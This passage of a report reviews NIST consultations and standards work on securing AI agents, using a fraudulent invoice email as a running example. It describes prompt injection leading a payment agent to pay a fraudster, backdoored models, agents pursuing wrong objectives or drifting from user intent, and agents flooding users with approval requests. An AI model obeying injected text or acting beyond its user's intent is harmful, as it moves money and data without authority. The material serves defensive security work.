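NIST plans five reports in this series, and the last, IR 8605D, will cover both single agents and groups of agents. The guidance on groups will be relevant to the invoice errand, because the assistant reads the email and a different agent pays the invoice. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The timetable already seems to have slipped. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October, it listed nothing newer than the January outline, and single-agent and multi-agent systems were still among the "proposed use cases".

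The October update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, because an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Earlier documents use the old name.

Until NIST publishes the agent overlay, an organisation has to choose the controls and fill in the blanks itself. It may also need stronger controls than the overlays' starting point, which assumes that a failure would do moderate harm. For example, a payment agent that can empty the company's account might belong in the high-impact category.

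### What NIST asked about agents

NIST ran two consultations on agents in early 2026. The first was the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on the security of AI systems. It was open for responses from 8 January to 9 March and covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as payment agents, but not ordinary chatbots.

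The request set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software and focused on three dangers that come from the model:

- Hostile data may mislead the model, during training or while it works.
- Someone may have planted a hidden backdoor in the model.
- A model that nobody has attacked may still pursue the wrong objective.

The invoice fraud is an example of the first. OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription without being asked belongs to the third, and a filter for malicious text would not catch it.

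One question was where existing cybersecurity practices "may not be appropriate" for agents, and another was how well developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The answer to the second depends heavily on the tool, since a developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but the company may never recover a bank transfer.

The second consultation was the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. It came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working demonstrations from commercial products. The NCCoE proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents and to publish a practice guide with details companies could copy.

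Most of its candidate standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, also appear in the IETF draft. Two others cover different parts of the problem. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) creates, updates and removes identities across many systems, so the company could use it to retire the payment agent everywhere at once. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) represents policies as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can update the policy in response to events. The company could use it to suspend payments to a supplier whenever someone changed that supplier's bank details, until a second person confirmed the change.

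Booth and colleagues also asked whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. Information-flow control solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help when the combined answer is more sensitive than its parts. For example, an employee might be allowed to read each supplier's prices but not a table comparing them all.

The project's most relevant proposal for invoice 4471 is to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that policies can take their origin into account. A demonstration would show how to record that origin, which is missing from the bank's audit record. The project covers agents inside an enterprise but excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It might show how the assistant should label an account number from an email, but it wouldn't show how to check a supplier's billing agent.

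### Agreement on principles, disagreement on the adaptation

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as AI 800-5, summarises the answers to the January request. Commenters widely agreed that agents present new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, promote standards and help organisations share information.

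The agreement that least privilege needs adapting for agents leaves open how much should change. People who accept it could want anything from a new permission for every invoice to just a mention of models in AC-6.

In response to the two consultations, industry groups mostly wanted NIST to build on what already exists. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the Better Identity Coalition argued that any discussion of agent security should start with identity. The coalitions also asked NIST to issue early, technology-neutral guidance and revise it often. That will be hard to do with an overlay due in 2027, though NIST's plan to revise earlier volumes as it learns from later ones would help.

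The OpenID Foundation group put more weight on deployment. It described a mismatch between the detailed decisions that people and agents expect from identity systems and the less mature systems that organisations have installed. If that is the main problem, helping organisations with the controls they already have will do more good than adding a new one to the catalogue.

Another open question was how long an agent's identity should last. SpruceID, an identity software company, wants agents to keep a persistent identity and receive short-lived permissions for each task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, favours short-lived identities instead. A persistent identity helps an investigator find every payment an agent has made over several months, while a short-lived one limits how long a thief can use it. A company could get both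 benefits by giving its payment agent a permanent name and replacing the agent's credentials every few minutes, as long as the logs preserved the name.

SpruceID also compares prompt injection to attacks on face recognition, such as holding a photograph or mask up to the camera. Engineers in that field expect these attacks and use several layers of protection because no single layer is enough. The comparison is helpful because designers should likewise expect the model to be misled at times, and the payment limits must still hold when it is. But unlike a mask attack, the invoice fraud doesn't depend on any agent faking its identity.

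More critical respondents thought that important controls were missing altogether. The *Response to NIST Request for Information* from one little-known respondent calls for:

- an evaluation of consequential actions before they run
- repeated verification over time
- a traceable record of authority along the delegation chain
- controls that consider whether an action can be reversed

"Missing" is too strong for some of these, since transaction tokens and the Agent Control Standard's hooks already cover parts of the first and third, even if few companies use them. The point about reversibility is stronger, because AC-6, IA-2 and AU-3 apply the same way to a draft email and a bank transfer. An overlay could require separate confirmation for irreversible actions, and an assessor could test that requirement.

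The *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* goes further and proposes credentials for an agent's behaviour that an organisation would check before deploying it. This could stop the bank from deploying an agent with a poor safety record. However, the payment agent might pass its tests in March and then follow instructions in a new kind of fraudulent email in April, while its credential is still valid.

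### What 600 responses can establish

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The count reflects interest in the topic, but we can't use it to estimate how many companies have unsafe agents, because respondents chose whether to take part and some sell the controls they recommend.

A consultation is useful for finding problems that nobody has counted yet, such as confusion over who should own an agent's identity, but measuring how common a flaw is takes a different method. Zhou and colleagues, for example, counted weak PKCE checks by sending requests to live MCP servers.

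Researchers could test whether a stricter limit under AC-6 (least privilege) reduces fraud by giving the same agents the same legitimate and manipulated invoices, with and without the stricter limit. They would then count the fraudulent payments and the legitimate ones that the limit blocked. AI 800-5 reports agreement that such principles remain relevant, which is a reasonable basis for choosing what to test first. NIST's separate report on monitoring, AI 800-4, also relies on expert opinion.

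### Old mistakes with new software

NIST began to draw lessons from the February consultation before the demonstration was ready. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes five habits that cause trouble:

| Habit | Why it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Sharing a person's credentials with an agent | Nobody can tell which of them acted |
| Giving agents fixed keys or long-lived tokens | Anyone who finds the credential can use it |
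| Granting broad access | An agent can reach data or tools that its task doesn't need |
| Running agents under an employee's local account | The agent has the employee's identity and access |
| Relying too heavily on human approval | People stop reading the requests |

The OpenID Foundation group had already described credential sharing at investment firms and insurers. Fisher and Galluzzo regard nearly all of these as familiar identity problems and recommend standards that companies can use now, including OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP. They also point to Rich Authorization Requests for finer permissions and to transaction tokens to pass limits between agents. NIST largely shares Lombardo's view that most of the parts exist, although Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that the standards will have to evolve.

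Running an agent on an employee's own computer causes several of the problems at once. The agent can act as the employee, its keys are often stored in ordinary files, and the company may not know that it exists. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest restricting such an agent through the software that runs it or placing it in a sandbox. A sandbox protects the computer's other files, but if the sandbox contains a bank token with broad permissions, the agent can still pay the fraudster.

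Consumers' own agents are harder to manage because a bank has no control over how they identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for secure logins, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage. The NCCoE project leaves consumers' agents for a possible later phase.

Fisher and Galluzzo compare an agent that keeps asking for human approval to an attacker who floods someone's phone with login requests until the person approves one. The agent's requests can wear down the user in the same way, even without an attacker. They also warn that elicitation, an MCP feature for asking a user for more information during a task, could be used to collect passwords. MCP's own guidance warns against using it for sensitive information.

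One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", which the user approves once before the agent starts. For the invoice, the plan might permit the assistant to find invoice 4471, look up the supplier in the register and pay up to 1,200 euros to the account found there. The employee would approve it before any agent had read the email, so the plan would not permit payment to the fraudster's account. Software would still have to enforce the plan, and Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that standards for human approval may not exist.

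Some readers of the post doubted that identity management can be extended this far. One wrote that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". That is true of a broad right to make payments, but a permission for one payment to one account does control what the agent does with it. Another reader raised a harder objection: every identity and authorization can be valid while the agent drifts from what the user intended. Better tokens would not reveal that drift unless someone had recorded the intention.

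A commenter from Hushmesh raised the problem of depending on other organisations' security. When the bank accepts a request from the company's agent, it also relies on the company's administrators, key storage and policy software. If the request passes through the accounting service, the bank relies on that service's administrators and systems too. Hushmesh is developing an alternative to existing identity systems, so it has an interest in finding them inadequate, but the dependency is real. An SP 800-53 assessment of the bank's own system would not reveal a careless administrator at the accounting service.

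### Final guidance on tokens

The token guidelines are further along than the overlays. NIST (2026) announced on 15 September that it had finalised its advice on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which the August post had cited as a draft, IR 8587. The guidelines cover tokens in general and are meant to help organisations avoid exposing them to attackers.

They address the kind of token theft that affected Drift's customers, but they can do little about the invoice 4471 fraud, which involves no stolen token.

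NIST's August post promised a follow-up on the principles that agents need. Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published it on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The tenets can help a company before it builds an identity system, but an assessor can't fail the finished system for departing from a blog post unless the company or its regulator has made the advice a requirement. The NCCoE plans further posts, an online collection of resources and formal publications.

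### Singapore's more direct approach

In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency invited comments on proposed controls rather than asking open questions. Its *Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* extends the agency's existing guidelines for AI systems. The addendum gives the people responsible for an agent system measures to apply and a way to assess the risks in the agent's workflow.

Specific proposed controls are more useful than a list of questions to a company about to connect an agent to its bank. Commenters can also criticise a specific control more easily than they can answer a general question about least privilege. But an agency that proposes controls early may have to revise them as agents change, and by then companies may have built systems around the first version.

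Singapore's guidance is voluntary, whereas US agencies use SP 800-53 when approving their systems. An agent overlay will come later than Singapore's guidance, but it could have more force once an agency adopts it. In either country, the company still has to turn general advice about limiting an agent into a rule for its own payments, such as accepting account numbers only from the supplier register.
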